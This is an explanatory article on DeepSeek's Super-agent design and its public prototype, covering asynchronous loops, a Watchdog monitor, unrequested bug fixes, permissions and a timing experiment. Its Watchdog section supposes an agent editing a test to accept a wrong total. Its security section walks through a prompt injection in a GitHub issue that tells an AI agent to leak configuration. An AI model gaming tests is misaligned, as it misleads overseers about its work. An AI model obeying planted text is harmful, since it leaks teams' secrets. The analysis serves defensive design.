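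The harness could call the model anyway, but the session would then contain a request without a result. Many providers' APIs reject such a session. If the API accepts it, the model may start the tests again because their result is missing.

Even a few slow calls cause long waits. Suppose a Worker makes nine calls of 20 seconds and one of ten minutes. A message that arrives at a random moment has a 77% chance of coming during the long call, and the average wait is almost four minutes.

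The Router has less of this problem because it doesn't run tests. It can reply within seconds that it has forwarded a change of plan to the Worker. But the Worker can't act on the change until its own tool returns, so the two layers allow quick replies without making the work easier to redirect.

### The asynchronous loop

The team's answer is an asynchronous ReAct loop, in which slow work runs in the background. For the tests, it could work like this:

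1. The model asks the harness to run the tests.
2. The harness starts them as a separate job and immediately returns a short receipt, such as "job 1 started". The request now has a result, so the session can go on.
3. The model does something else or ends its turn. If a message arrives, the harness calls the model to handle it.
4. When the tests finish, the harness adds their result to the session as a new event, much like another chat message, and calls the model again.

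Zimubang compares this to a waiter who passes an order to the kitchen and returns to the other guests instead of standing by the stove. In the ten-call example, the average wait falls from almost four minutes to about two seconds, because a message now waits only for the short calls.

爱范儿 reports that DeepSeek had built the asynchronous loop into Harness by the release but hadn't turned it on by default. A team using the standard settings therefore got the loop that waits.

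With the asynchronous loop, people can change or stop a task halfway through. In this made-up timeline, W-17 is testing its first fix, which rounds every total to two decimals:

| Time | Event | Ordinary loop | Asynchronous loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:00 | W-17 starts the tests | The session waits | The tests run as job 1 |
| 14:01 | A reviewer asks for whole-cent prices instead | The message waits | W-17 cancels job 1 and starts changing how the program stores prices |
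| 14:07 | The new code is ready to test (asynchronous loop only) | The session still waits | The new tests run as job 2 |
| 14:09 | The reviewer writes "Stop, accounting has to agree first" | The message waits | W-17 cancels job 2 and reports that it has stopped |
| 14:10 | The original tests finish (ordinary loop only) | W-17 receives the results and both messages | Nothing is running |

The ordinary loop works well here because W-17 reads both messages together and never starts on an unapproved change. With the asynchronous loop, it has spent eight minutes on that change, which would have been a head start if the reviewer hadn't written again. People often change their minds during a discussion, so a fast agent may need an instruction to wait briefly before acting on a new proposal.

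Stopping a job also doesn't undo what it has already done. Cancelling the tests ends the process, but any files W-17 has edited stay edited, and any comment it has posted stays on GitHub.

Background jobs can also return results that are out of date. If W-17 lets job 1 run to the end, the message "all tests passed" may arrive after W-17 has replaced the code they checked. If W-17 edits files while the tests are still using them, the result may describe a mixture of old and new code. An ordinary loop avoids both problems because the session does nothing else during the tests. An asynchronous loop needs a separate copy of the code for each job and a label on each result showing which version of the code it applies to.

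### Stepping in when there is no session to open

With an ordinary coding agent, a developer can open the session, read the last few steps and press stop. A Super-agent hides its sessions, so people need another way to check on the work and stop it. How they should do this is still undecided, and is part of the product question that the design article separates from the architecture.

Stopping a task is difficult partly because the request may not identify which one to stop. A comment on a pull request usually has a clear target, because the Worker that opened the pull request subscribes to that Thread. But if someone writes "stop that" in the group chat while three Workers are busy, the Router has to infer which task they mean. If it picks the wrong one, it stops a useful job and lets the unwanted one continue.

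People also need to know when an agent should be stopped. A developer watching a session might see after two minutes that the agent has opened the wrong file. The Super-agent design doesn't show tool calls in the chat, and a Worker that has misunderstood its task may have nothing to report until it opens a pull request, perhaps after an hour of work on the wrong thing.

A page listing all current tasks, each with a one-line status and a stop button, would help with both problems. But if developers felt they had to check twelve status lines every ten minutes, they would be doing much of the work the system was meant to remove. The page would probably work best if they rarely had to open it, which depends on how often Workers go wrong.

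### Moving the agent off the laptop

A local agent stops when its computer goes off, so the team separates the parts that such an agent keeps together. It borrows the idea from large data systems, where one set of machines does the calculations and another stores the data. If a calculating machine fails, another can take over without losing the data. In the Super-agent design, as 爱范儿 describes it, the parts go in different places:

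| Part | What it contains for the rounding bug | Where it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | The agent loop, which calls the model and decides on the next step | The cloud |
| State | The session so far, including the reviewer's request for whole cents | A database |
| Environment | The program's code, the files and the tools for testing it | The user's machine |

A daemon, a small program that runs in the background, connects the user's machine to the cloud. It receives commands such as "run the tests", carries them out and sends back the results. The loop doesn't have to store anything permanently, so if the cloud machine restarts, the loop can load the session from the database and continue.

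Zimubang presents the separation as a remedy for contexts that grow too long during continuous work. This seems to confuse keeping a session safe with keeping its context short. Storing a long session in a database protects it but doesn't shorten it, because the model still has to process whatever the harness loads. Summaries and lookups by identifier keep the context short.

The separation also creates a security risk, because the daemon runs commands from the cloud. An attacker who took over the loop could run commands on every connected laptop. Keeping the code on the laptop doesn't keep it private either, since any file the model reads goes to the cloud and may end up in the session record.

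### What happens when the laptop goes offline

Suppose W-17 is working on a developer's laptop at the end of the day:

1. At 17:30, the loop sends a command to run the tests, and the daemon starts them.
2. At 17:32, the developer closes the laptop. The loop receives no result, but the database still holds the session up to that command.
3. At 18:00, a colleague comments that the totals must also be right when a customer uses a discount code. The cloud part can still receive the comment, and the model can include it in its plan. It can't open the code to see how discounts work.
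4. At 8:45 the next morning, the laptop reconnects. The loop finds out what happened to the tests, runs them again if necessary and goes on to the discount codes.

Press reports differ on whether tasks can continue while the computer is offline. 钱 and colleagues write that they can, while 爱范儿 writes that they can resume once it is back online. For a coding task, 爱范儿's account is more accurate, because W-17 can reason about discounts at 18:00 but can't change or test anything until the morning. A task that needs only email and a calendar could continue all night, since both are online.

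Keeping the code on an always-on server would avoid the interruption, but the team wants a Super-agent to work in the user's real environment, which may include a program or test device that exists only on the developer's desk.

The hardest part of resuming is handling the command that was running when the connection dropped. If only the network failed, a test run may have finished on the laptop without the daemon being able to send the result. If the laptop shut down, the tests stopped partway. The cloud can't determine which happened until the daemon reconnects. Repeating a test run is usually harmless, but repeating a command that posts a comment or makes a payment could post or pay twice. The daemon therefore needs to keep a log on disk with an identifier and result for each command, so that the loop can check the old command before sending a new one. A payment could still be repeated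 if the laptop loses power after making it but before writing the log entry.

The code may also have changed overnight. If the developer worked on the train without a connection, W-17's record of the files is out of date, and W-17 should read them again before editing anything.

### Why the Watchdog is outside the agent

A saved session lets an agent restart after a crash, but a crashed program can't report its own crash, so the team uses a separate program, the Watchdog, to detect it. Engineers have long used the same name for a timer in small computers, such as those in cars. The timer runs independently of the main program, which has to reset it at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and restarts the computer.

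An agent can also fail when its software is running correctly. For example, W-17 might wrongly conclude that the rounding error comes from the tax calculation, edit that code, see the test fail, and edit the same code again. If it judges its own progress, it relies on the same context that led it to the tax calculation. A separate checker can review the record without having worked from that theory.

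According to Zimubang, ordinary monitoring shows only whether an agent is down, while the Watchdog also checks whether the task is advancing and whether it has gone off course. 爱范儿 calls it an AI supervisor that looks for useless loops and tries to repair the faults it finds. Neither account gives the Watchdog's criteria, but a session record contains some clues. The Worker is probably making progress if the number of failing tests drops from six to two, and probably stuck if the same test fails five times with the same message or each edit reverses the previous one.

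The right repair depends on the fault. After a crash, restarting the agent from its saved session may be enough. Restarting is less useful for a loop, because the same model with the same record will probably make the same choice again. The Watchdog would have to change something, for instance by pointing out the repetition or starting a new session with a short summary of what has failed. If that doesn't work, it should ask a person.

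### How it compares with a timeout

A simpler safeguard is a timeout, such as a rule that restarts any agent that has shown no activity for 30 minutes. It costs almost nothing and always works the same way, but it measures only time:

| Situation | 30-minute inactivity timeout | A model that checks the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent has crashed | Restarts it after 30 minutes | Can detect the crash at the next check |
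| A set of tests runs silently for 40 minutes | Stops the tests too early | Can see that they took 40 minutes last time |
| The agent repeats a failed edit every minute | Never triggers, because there is always activity | Can recognise the repetition |
| The agent works steadily on the wrong bug | Never triggers | Can compare the work with the original request |

A limit on total time would eventually end the last two cases, but it would also end difficult jobs that are going well.

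Using the model to judge progress consumes tokens and produces false alarms. With 20 Workers and a check every ten minutes, an eight-hour day has 960 checks. If the model wrongly reports a loop in 1% of them, it interrupts healthy Workers about ten times a day. Requiring two loop verdicts in a row before interrupting would reduce this to about once every ten days if the errors were independent. The real improvement would be smaller because the second check covers mostly the same record as the first.

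A model can also miss loops. If W-17 switches between two failed approaches every 40 minutes and the Watchdog is given only the last 20 minutes, the work looks normal at each check. Changes of plan can cause false alarms. The Watchdog may mistake the switch to whole cents for a departure from the task unless it has the reviewer's comment as well as the original request.

Misleading progress is harder to catch. Suppose W-17 can't fix the total of 30.299999999999997 and changes the test to accept this number. The number of failing tests falls to zero, just as it would after a successful repair. To catch this, the Watchdog would have to read the changed test and work out what the restaurant should charge. If it runs on the same model as the Worker, it may accept the Worker's bad justification for the change.

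The Watchdog can crash too. A plain timer is enough to restart it, but can't tell whether its judgments are any good.

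## DeepSeek's reports from its own use: fixing bugs nobody asked it to fix

The design article includes two examples of work by DeepSeek's internal instance. According to the report East Money published with the article, the instance runs continuously. Its regular jobs are reproducing and fixing bugs, responding to code reviews and helping to develop DeepSeek Harness.

Reproducing a bug means making it happen again on purpose. For the restaurant program, a Worker would enter three starters at 10.10 each and check whether the total is 30.299999999999997 again. A developer who can trigger a bug at will can check whether a fix has removed it.

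When the instance works on Harness, it changes the software it runs on. The developers benefit because they depend on Harness every day and soon notice when something breaks. But a bad change, such as one to the way Harness stores sessions, could disable the agent that would otherwise repair it, so the team needs an older version to fall back on. TechNode reports that the public prototype grew out of this daily work.

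### A task that moves from a group chat to GitHub

One of the two examples is a screenshot of a single task that spans a group chat and a pull request review. According to 爱范儿, the developers settle on an approach in the chat and later change the requirements in a GitHub comment, and the agent adjusts its work.

For the restaurant program, this would be the switch from rounding to whole cents. The Worker has to recognise that the reviewer's comment replaces the earlier decision, and it still needs other details from the chat. A separate GitHub bot would have the comment but not the chat, so somebody would have to copy those details over.

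The example is good evidence that the instance can carry a task from one place to another. It is a fairly easy case, though, because a subscription to the pull request is enough to bring the comment to the right Worker. A change announced in a different group, in a message that does not name the task, would be a harder test.

### A fix that arrives during the discussion

In the other example, the instance follows a group chat, identifies a defect people are discussing and submits a pull request with a fix, although nobody has mentioned the instance. According to 爱范儿, the team was still discussing how to solve the problem when the pull request appeared.

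This requires more judgment than the chat-to-GitHub example. The agent has to infer from a conversation between people that there is a bug and that an attempt to fix it would be welcome. It also has to find the cause without asking anyone for details.

An early pull request can help a discussion by giving people an actual change to try out. It can also push them towards the solution it implements. If three developers are deciding between rounding and whole cents and a finished rounding fix appears, they may accept it because it already exists. If they choose whole cents, somebody has to close the pull request.

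DeepSeek says in the caption that the agent found the defect and submitted the fix, but not whether anyone merged it. The public prototype wouldn't have submitted the fix under its default settings.

### Speculative execution

The team borrows the idea behind the unprompted fix from speculative execution in processor design. A processor does work before it is clear whether the result will be needed, and discards the result if it isn't.

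A processor often can't determine its next step until it has a value from main memory, which can take hundreds of cycles to fetch. For example, an ordering program might subtract 10% if the customer has a discount code. Instead of waiting to find out, the processor predicts the answer from earlier outcomes and continues. If the prediction turns out to be right, the processor keeps the results, avoiding the wait. Otherwise, it discards them and takes the other path, having wasted some energy and a little time.

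Other developers have applied the same idea to agents. *Speculative Programmatic Tool Calling* (Zhang, 2026) proposes starting tool calls while the model is still writing the code that contains them, so that the result is ready if the finished code makes the call. In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Beerel, 2026), a small, fast model predicts several of a larger model's next actions and carries them out on a separate copy of the environment. If the larger model chooses the same first action, the system adopts the remaining steps as well. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, this cut running time by 44.9% compared with taking one step at a time, although the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

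In those two systems, somebody has already requested the task, and software can check each guess against what the main model does next. DeepSeek's agent guesses that people will want the task done at all. Software can't check that guess, so a person has to review a pull request. A bad one may take 15 minutes of a developer's time, whereas a processor's wrong guess takes none.

The agent must also be able to discard its work completely. Deleting an edited copy of the code doesn't refund a real card that the Worker charged to reproduce a payment bug, so speculative work needs a test environment with no connection to real customers.

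According to 爱范儿, speculative execution could also suit a personal assistant. When a meeting invitation arrives, the assistant could check the calendar, collect background material and draft a reply. The user would then only have to confirm the draft, and the assistant would drop it if the user wasn't interested in the meeting.

### "Silently reproduce and fix", step by step

DeepSeek put the idea into practice with a written policy called "silently reproduce and fix" (静默复现并修复), which it set up for an internal user group. The policy covers bug reports and discussions about how to change the software. Zimubang and 爱范儿 both describe how it works, and for the waiter's message about table 6 it would go like this:

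1. The message passes the filter, and a model decides that it fits the policy.
2. The Router gives the task to a Worker. Nobody in the chat receives a confirmation.
3. The Worker tries to reproduce the wrong total. If it can't, the attempt ends and the agent stays quiet.
4. If the wrong total appears again, the Worker looks for the cause and a way to fix it. If the fix turns out to be complicated, the agent also stays quiet.
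5. If the Worker has confirmed the bug and found a relatively simple fix, it submits a pull request.
6. A developer reviews the change and decides whether to accept it.

Zimubang contrasts this with an ordinary agent that immediately replies that it is looking into the problem, sends a progress report ten minutes later and announces after half an hour that it couldn't reproduce the bug. If 50 people in the group each spend ten seconds on each of these three messages, they spend 25 minutes in total without getting a result. According to Constantin, DeepSeek itself warns that an agent working for a whole team can waste everyone's attention.

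In the prototype's documentation, DeepSeek applies this reasoning to everything the agent sends. Zimubang writes that DeepSeek sees each message, notification, question and setting as taking up people's attention, and wants to remove any that aren't useful enough to justify that. While working, the agent should message people only when it has a usable result, needs a person to decide something or can't complete the task.

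The agent should report a failure to anyone who requested the task, since that person is waiting for an answer. Under the silent policy, it reports nothing, on the assumption that nobody is waiting. But somebody may well expect a reply, and a developer may start on the same bug at 10:05 without knowing that a Worker started at 10:03. They would then produce two fixes for one bug, wasting the developer's time.

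Developers also can't take silence as a sign that the program is fine. The filter may have dropped the message, the Worker may have failed to reproduce the bug, the fix may have been too complicated, or the attempt may still be running.

The rule about complicated fixes wastes some useful work, because by that point the Worker has confirmed that the bug exists and may have found its cause, which is often most of the job. A compromise would be to save the reproduction steps without announcing them. If somebody later asked the agent to fix the totals, the Router could look up the earlier attempt by its identifier, and a new Worker could start from there.

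Favouring simple fixes may also favour superficial ones. It takes one line of code to round the total just before the program prints it, while storing prices in whole cents affects every part of the program that handles money. Under the policy, the agent would probably submit the one-line change, even if the developers would prefer the thorough repair. A reviewer can reject the change, but only if they notice that it just hides the error.

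### When discarded attempts are worth their cost

Each attempt costs computation, whether or not anything comes of it. The policy saves attention only if the fixes it delivers are good enough to be worth reviewing. For a large number of attempts, we can write the condition as

aS > R + C/d

with these terms:

- S is the value of the developer time that a good fix saves, on average.
- a is the share of delivered fixes that the team accepts and keeps.
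- R is the cost of the time a developer spends reviewing one delivered fix.
- C is the average cost of computation for one attempt.
- d is the share of attempts that lead to a delivered fix.

The left side is the average saving for each pull request the agent submits. The right side is the cost of one review plus the computation behind that pull request, including discarded attempts. If one attempt in five leads to a pull request, d is 0.2 and each pull request has to cover the computation cost of five attempts.

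Suppose a developer's time costs $1 a minute, a good fix saves an hour and a review takes 15 minutes, so S is $60 and R is $15. If an attempt costs $2 in computation, the team has to accept at least this share of the fixes to break even:

| Attempts that lead to a pull request (d) | Computation per pull request (C/d) | Acceptance rate needed (a) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $4 | 32% |
| 20% | $10 | 42% |
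| 10% | $20 | 58% |
| 5% | $40 | 92% |

If computation were free, the condition would shrink to aS > R, and an acceptance rate above 25% would be enough. Cheaper models help, but they can't make an agent worthwhile if its acceptance rate is below 25%, because reviewing all its fixes would cost more than the accepted ones save.

A team can raise the acceptance rate by telling the agent to deliver only the fixes most likely to be right. Suppose a lenient policy turns 100 attempts into 20 pull requests and the team accepts ten. That saves $600, minus $300 for reviews and $200 for computation, which leaves $100. A stricter policy might produce ten pull requests, of which the team accepts eight. That saves only $480, but reviews cost $150 and computation still costs $200, which leaves $130. The stricter policy saves $30 more even though it fixes two fewer bugs, which supports DeepSeek's choice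 to have the agent send nothing in doubtful cases.

An unrequested fix may take longer to review than one the reviewer asked for, because a reviewer who wasn't in the chat first has to find out what the bug is and whether it matters. The agent may also fix small bugs that no developer would ever have fixed. Such a fix saves no developer time, but it still improves the program, so S should include some value for that.

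The inequality also leaves out the damage from a bad fix that gets through review. If a wrong change to the totals overcharges customers for a week, it could cancel the savings from many good fixes. A team should be much more careful with unrequested changes to payments than with spelling fixes on the menu page.

The result can differ between DeepSeek and other companies because DeepSeek runs its own models and probably spends less on each attempt than a customer who pays per token. A team can also limit the expense by having the agent look for work less often. According to Zimubang, Anthropic's Duet checks only every few hours so that background jobs don't quickly use up the customer's allowance.

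### How much two examples can show

DeepSeek's reports show that the instance runs and has produced fixes of this kind, and there is no particular reason to doubt the screenshots. The design has many parts that could fail together, so a working example is better evidence that it works than a diagram would be.

But DeepSeek chose both examples, and a company naturally picks ones that went well. Two good fixes could come from three attempts or from 2,000. No figures have turned up for how many attempts the instance has made, how many of its fixes the developers accepted or how often it mistook an ordinary remark for a bug. Without them, nobody outside DeepSeek can fill in a, d or C in the inequality. DeepSeek's separate experiment doesn't supply the acceptance rate either. 钱 and colleagues report that the team acknowledges it didn't assess the quality of real code.

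Even DeepSeek's developers could easily get too favourable an impression from daily use. They see a pull request when an attempt succeeds, but the policy keeps failed attempts out of the chat, so they may remember five helpful fixes and never learn about the 200 attempts that led nowhere.

The setting probably helps too, since the people reporting bugs work at DeepSeek and many presumably know what a useful bug report contains. The team also has the full source code of Harness and can run it on an ordinary computer. The agent would have much more trouble reproducing a bug that appeared only on a restaurant's old till with a particular card reader.

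DeepSeek could answer most of these questions from its own records. If the internal instance stores its sessions in a database, as the design article proposes, the team could count the attempts, including the silent ones, and compare them with the pull requests that developers merged and didn't later revert.

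## The public code: what the prototype accepts, does and leaves out

Unlike the internal instance, dsh-superagent has public code. It requires DeepSeek Harness, and DeepSeek specifies one pre-release version, 0.2.1-rc.3. Each installation works on a single GitHub repository, and connecting it to Feishu is optional, as TechNode notes.

### A request on GitHub, step by step

Constantin outlines how a request moves through the prototype, and Leiphone adds details from the source code. Suppose a developer called Lin wants the agent to fix the order totals in the restaurant program:

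1. Lin opens an issue about the totals and mentions the agent's GitHub account.
2. The prototype asks GitHub for new notifications every 60 seconds, and finds the mention.
3. The host, the ordinary program that runs the agent's sessions, checks whether Lin may ask for work.
4. The main session, which is the prototype's Router, opens a Ticket and gives the task to a Worker.
5. The Worker finds the fault in its own session, changes the code and opens a pull request.
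6. The agent replies in Lin's issue with the pull request.

If Lin had asked in a Feishu chat, the pull request would still be on GitHub, but the reply would appear in the chat.

Leiphone compares a Ticket to the order slip in a restaurant kitchen. A Ticket represents one accepted job, while a Thread is the discussion around it. If someone reports in Lin's issue that the kitchen printer now prints everything twice, the issue's Thread may end up with two Tickets.

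The 60-second interval delays a fix by at most a minute, which hardly matters when the fix itself takes several. But Leiphone found a timing fault at this step that makes the prototype skip some new issues.

The prototype also has a web panel that lists what needs a human's attention, and Leiphone's reporters used it to see how many Workers were running. A developer can check this one page instead of opening every session, which helps with the problem of hidden sessions. The panel is less useful when a Worker misinterprets its task and doesn't flag it for a human. It also can't list a request that the prototype skipped.

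### Who can start work

According to Pogorelec, the agent starts work when an allowed user asks for something or when a rule the team has written covers a message. A team can also open a chat or a part of GitHub to requests, which lets anyone there start a task by mentioning the agent, even if they aren't on the list of allowed users.

The prototype has a default mode and a mode called "auto". Here is how they would treat five messages about the restaurant program, assuming that the team's rules cover the last three:

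| Message | Default mode | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lin, an allowed user, mentions the agent | Accepts the task | Accepts the task |
| An unlisted waiter mentions the agent in an opened chat | Accepts the task | Accepts the task |
| The waiter reports a wrong total without mentioning the agent | Records that it would have accepted | Accepts the task |
| A bot posts that the nightly tests have failed | Records that it would have accepted | Accepts the task |
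| An unlisted accountant adds a request to Lin's issue | Records that it would have accepted | Accepts the task |

The host enforces the lists and rules, so nobody can change them by writing to the agent. An outsider might write in an issue, "I'm the new head of development, please add me to the list." A language model with the list in its instructions might accept this request. The host checks the sender's account against the list, however convincing the message is. Comments and quoted documents can't give the agent new permissions either.

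Letting anyone use the agent is riskier on a public repository than in a Feishu group, where "anyone" means the group's members. On a public repository, it could mean anyone with a GitHub account, and strangers could use up the team's tokens by repeatedly mentioning the agent. A team with public code should probably limit access there to its list of allowed users.

### Unrequested work and the switch to "auto"

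With the default settings, the public code doesn't offer fixes unasked. When a message doesn't prompt the agent directly, the agent only records it and doesn't start a Worker. Several press reports give the impression that the code offers unrequested fixes as soon as a team installs it. Smith (2026), in *DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions*, writes that the prototype can start bug fixes without direct prompting, and Bloomberg described it similarly. The unrequested fix in DeepSeek's screenshot came from the internal instance.

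A team that wants such fixes has to switch to auto, and DeepSeek advises it to review the records first. The records let the team test its rules before any Worker spends time on a task. Suppose the agent would have accepted 50 messages in two weeks, and 40 of them reported real faults. If the team finds one unnecessary task in five too many, it can change its rules and try again.

A short trial can make the agent look better than it is. If one in ten of its choices is wrong, there is still a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that 20 records contain no mistake. With 50 records, the chance is about 0.5%. The records also don't show which real faults the agent would have ignored. Somebody has to read a few days of chat and compare it with the records to find those.

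Because no Worker runs, the team also learns nothing about the quality of the fixes. To test that without switching to auto, an allowed user can pick a message from the records and mention the agent underneath it, which turns the message into an explicit request.

For a small team, requiring a mention for each task may be good enough permanently. With five worthwhile reports a day, writing the mentions takes perhaps a minute or two, and a person has checked each task before it uses the most expensive model. Auto is more useful when reports arrive at night, when nobody reads the chat closely, or when the agent's choices are so reliable that the human check rarely changes anything.

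### When the agent should speak, and what it should ask

According to Constantin, under DeepSeek's manual the agent should be as useful as it can while taking up very little of people's attention. These aims can conflict, because an agent that never asks questions takes up no attention but may spend an hour rounding totals when the team wanted whole-cent prices.

The project's rules settle part of the conflict. The agent should stay quiet unless it has a result, needs a decision or can't finish. When it needs a decision, it should ask one specific question at a time.

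For example, the Worker on the totals might find that the receipts still rely on decimal prices. Lin could answer "Should I change the receipts in the same pull request?" in a few seconds. "How should I handle prices?" would be a poor question, because Lin would first have to work out what the problem is.

Asking one question at a time keeps each message short, but it can make a task much slower. If Lin takes two hours to answer each message, three separate questions take six hours, while a single message with all three takes two. The rule makes most sense when the answer to one question decides whether the agent needs to ask the next. For example, if Lin says to leave the receipts alone, the agent doesn't need to ask how to print cents on them.

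The agent can reduce the delay by working on other parts of the task while it waits. It could also make a reasonable assumption and state it in the pull request, where Lin can correct it during review. That works well for choices that are easy to reverse, such as the wording of an error message, but badly for a change to how the program stores every price.

### Who merges the changes

By default, people merge pull requests themselves, but GitHub also offers auto-merge. When someone turns it on for a pull request, GitHub merges the change as soon as it meets the project's requirements, such as passing tests and a colleague's approval, so the developer doesn't have to come back later to merge it.

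GitHub's records name the account that switched on auto-merge as the one that merged the change. For this reason, the agent leaves the feature alone unless a team changes its instructions. Otherwise, the project's history would list the agent as both the author of the change and the one who merged it. If the new totals overcharged customers a month later, the team couldn't tell from that entry which person accepted the change.

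A team can change this in a prompt called "Delivery requirements", where it describes in plain language how the agent should hand over its work. If the team names another account for merging, people no longer have to merge every change themselves. Everyone can see that a merge was automatic if the account is obviously a bot, whereas a merge from Lin's account would look like Lin's decision, even if Lin never opened the pull request.

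According to Pogorelec, the host adds no merge logic of its own. The host's code decides whether the accountant can start a task, but automatic merging depends on a model following a prompt. This makes the control on merging weaker, because models usually follow such a prompt but can misread it or be distracted by other text in the session.

GitHub's settings can make up for this. A team can require an approving review before anyone merges into the main code, and GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. The agent then can't merge its change alone, even if the model doesn't follow its prompt. A team that wants human review should set this up before giving the agent an account.

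### What the article describes and the code lacks

Leiphone's reporters read the source code module by module. They found most of the parts that assign and track work, including the two layers, the two-stage filter and the subscriptions. The biggest gaps are in the parts meant to keep the agent running.

| Part of the design | Article | Public code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources of work | Chats, email, calendars, code reviews and test results | One GitHub repository and, optionally, Feishu |
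| Router's tools | The Router may not need Bash, the command line | The Router has Bash |
| Computation and state | The loop runs in the cloud and a database stores the session | No such separation |
| User's device | The agent stays connected to the user's own machine | No continuous operation on the device |
| Watchdog | A model judges whether the agent is making progress | No model-judged Watchdog |
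| Unrequested fixes | The agent tries them in the background | By default, the agent only records the request |

DeepSeek's introductory notes mention that the code has gaps, so those gaps don't mean the company misled anyone. Leiphone considers it reasonable for a research prototype to come without a cloud service. The confusion comes mainly from articles that describe the full design and then link to the public code.

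Because the prototype has no separate half in the cloud, it still has a problem that the design was meant to remove. If Lin installs it on a laptop and closes the laptop at 17:30, it can't read a colleague's comment at 18:00. Running it on an always-on server would avoid this, but the server would have no access to the devices on Lin's desk.

Without a model-judged Watchdog, a Worker that keeps editing the wrong file may continue until it stops on its own or somebody notices. A team could at least cap the bill by limiting the time or tokens per task. The team would also have to check the panel more often, which takes some of the attention the prototype is supposed to save.

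Of DeepSeek's four properties, the public code does best on parallel work and on keeping one task connected across GitHub and Feishu. It is proactive only after a team has written rules and switched to auto. It falls furthest short of the article on persistence.

The release also leaves out the code DeepSeek used for the article's experiment. Other researchers can run the prototype, but they would have to build their own stream of messages to check DeepSeek's measurements.

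### A message can't widen permissions, but it can still mislead the agent

Smith names permissions and the security of the development pipeline among the challenges the prototype creates for software teams. DeepSeek handles permissions through the host, which decides who can ask for work. This stops strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but not from writing text that the agent reads while working for someone else.

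Language models receive instructions and information in the same form, as text, and can't always tell them apart. An attacker can take advantage of this by putting instructions into something the model will read, such as a bug report. This is called prompt injection. With the prototype, it might go like this:

1. A stranger opens an issue that describes a real bug. Further down, the text also tells any AI agent reading it to copy the project's configuration into its answer.
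2. The host ignores the stranger, who isn't on the list.
3. Lin sees a useful bug report and asks the agent to fix it.
4. The host checks Lin's account and accepts the task, as it should.
5. The Worker reads the whole issue, including the stranger's instructions.

If the Worker obeys, it gains no new permissions. It could already read the configuration file, which it needs to run the program, and it could already open pull requests. The stranger has only influenced how the Worker uses its existing permissions, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

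In 2025 and 2026, security researchers repeatedly showed that text in GitHub issues could redirect coding agents. In one 2025 demonstration, a developer made a request they were entitled to make, asking an agent to go through the open issues of a public project. The agent read a planted issue and published information from the developer's private projects in a pull request. Newer models resist such attacks better, but a team that connects an agent to a public repository should still expect an attack to succeed occasionally.

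The host's check is still worth having because it forces the stranger to write a report good enough for an allowed user to pass on, and Lin may notice the odd paragraph at the end. Without the check, the stranger could mention the agent and keep trying until something worked.

Auto mode can remove that obstacle. If a team rule has the agent take on every bug report in the repository, the stranger's issue may start a Worker without Lin reading it. Switching to auto therefore affects security as well as convenience. A team could limit its rules to reports from staff, or use auto only in closed chats.

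Human review can protect the main code, because a reviewer can refuse to merge a malicious change, but it may come too late to stop a leak. If the Worker copies a password into a pull request on a public repository, anyone can read it before the review begins. Closing the pull request won't help if somebody has already saved the password, so the team has to replace it.

The Router's access to the Bash command line makes the problem somewhat worse. The Router reads messages from every connected chat and from GitHub, so it's the session most likely to read hostile text. A misled Router could assign a silly task or post a strange reply even without Bash, but with it the Router may also be able to read files or run programs on the machine. Leaving Bash out, as in the design article, would be better for security and make little difference to routing, since a Router that only assigns work and answers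 people has little use for a command line.

The most reliable protection is to give the agent less to misuse. A team can run it under a separate system account, keep real customer data and payment keys off the machine, and limit its GitHub account to the one repository. A misled Worker could still damage its own copy of the code or waste tokens, but it would have few secrets to leak. These limits also make the agent less capable. For example, it can't reproduce a bug that occurs only with real payment data.

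### What the agent may repeat, and to whom

People in the chat can lose privacy even if nobody attacks the system. To notice the waiter's complaint about table 6, the agent has to process messages that nobody addressed to it, some of which will be about illness, holidays or a colleague's mistakes. People may have agreed to an agent that fixes bugs without considering that everything they write could go to a language model provider.

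The Router's shared memory can also expose private information. Suppose the managers write in their own chat that a branch will close in March, and that the ordering program must stop taking bookings for it. The Router passes this to a Worker, which explains in its pull request that the branch is closing. All the developers can now read this, perhaps before the branch's staff have been told. This can happen even when the agent works as designed, because it is meant to carry useful context from one place to another.

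A strict rule would let the agent use information only in places where every reader can already see the original message. This would protect the managers' plans, but it would stop the agent from using a decision from a small developer chat on a pull request that the whole company can see. DeepSeek presents this kind of link as an advantage. A softer rule would let a Worker use the information but not repeat it. The pull request would then say only that the program stops taking bookings for one branch in March, and most colleagues could guess the rest.

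DeepSeek doesn't present this as solved. Security and privacy are one of the four open questions in the article's eighth part.

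## DeepSeek's experiment on a simulated message stream

In a small experiment described in the design article, DeepSeek gave simulated messages to a Super-agent and a more ordinary agent, and measured how long each took to finish the work in them.

According to 爱范儿, each run had about 300 messages imitating a group chat and the notices from automated tests on GitHub. The agent had to find the 20 or so real requests for work and ignore the rest. DeepSeek ran each arrangement five times.

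The ordinary agent was a single session that received everything in one conversation. Its model had a tool for starting subagents but didn't have to use it.

A simulated stream allows a fair comparison, because both agents can get the same messages and DeepSeek knows in advance which ones are requests. In a real chat, one agent might get fewer messages than the other. But invented messages tend to be clearer than real ones. Someone who writes 20 requests for an experiment will probably make them look like requests, and may not think of an indirect one like "great, another free soup".

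李 describes the tested system only as a Super-agent based on the article's ideas. The times reported for that system may therefore not apply to the public code, which lacks parts of the design.

### Completion times

钱 and colleagues report that the Super-agent's median completion time was 12.4 minutes and its 95th percentile was 15.7 minutes. The single session's 95th percentile was 29.5 minutes, almost twice as long.

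The median is the time within which half of the tasks finished, and the 95th percentile is the time within which 95% finished. Five runs with 20 requests each make about 100 tasks. If DeepSeek combined all the runs, the Super-agent finished about 50 tasks within 12.4 minutes and about 95 within 15.7 minutes.

The 95th percentile is a sensible measure for an agent that serves a whole team, because people remember the request that took half an hour. But it depends on very few tasks. If the single session got stuck in one of its five runs, the last few tasks of that run could determine the figure.

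The Super-agent's task times were also steady, with a 95th percentile only 27% above the median. 钱 and colleagues give no median for the single session, so we can't make the same calculation for it. The single session may have finished a typical task in 13 minutes and been slow only when several requests came at once, in which case most people would hardly have noticed a difference between the two. Or it may have typically needed 20 minutes, which would be a much stronger result for the Super-agent.

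### The single session never used its subagents

The model in the single session never called the subagent tool in the five runs. It did all the work in one conversation, while the Super-agent could give each request to a separate Worker. The experiment therefore compares doing tasks one after another with doing them at the same time.

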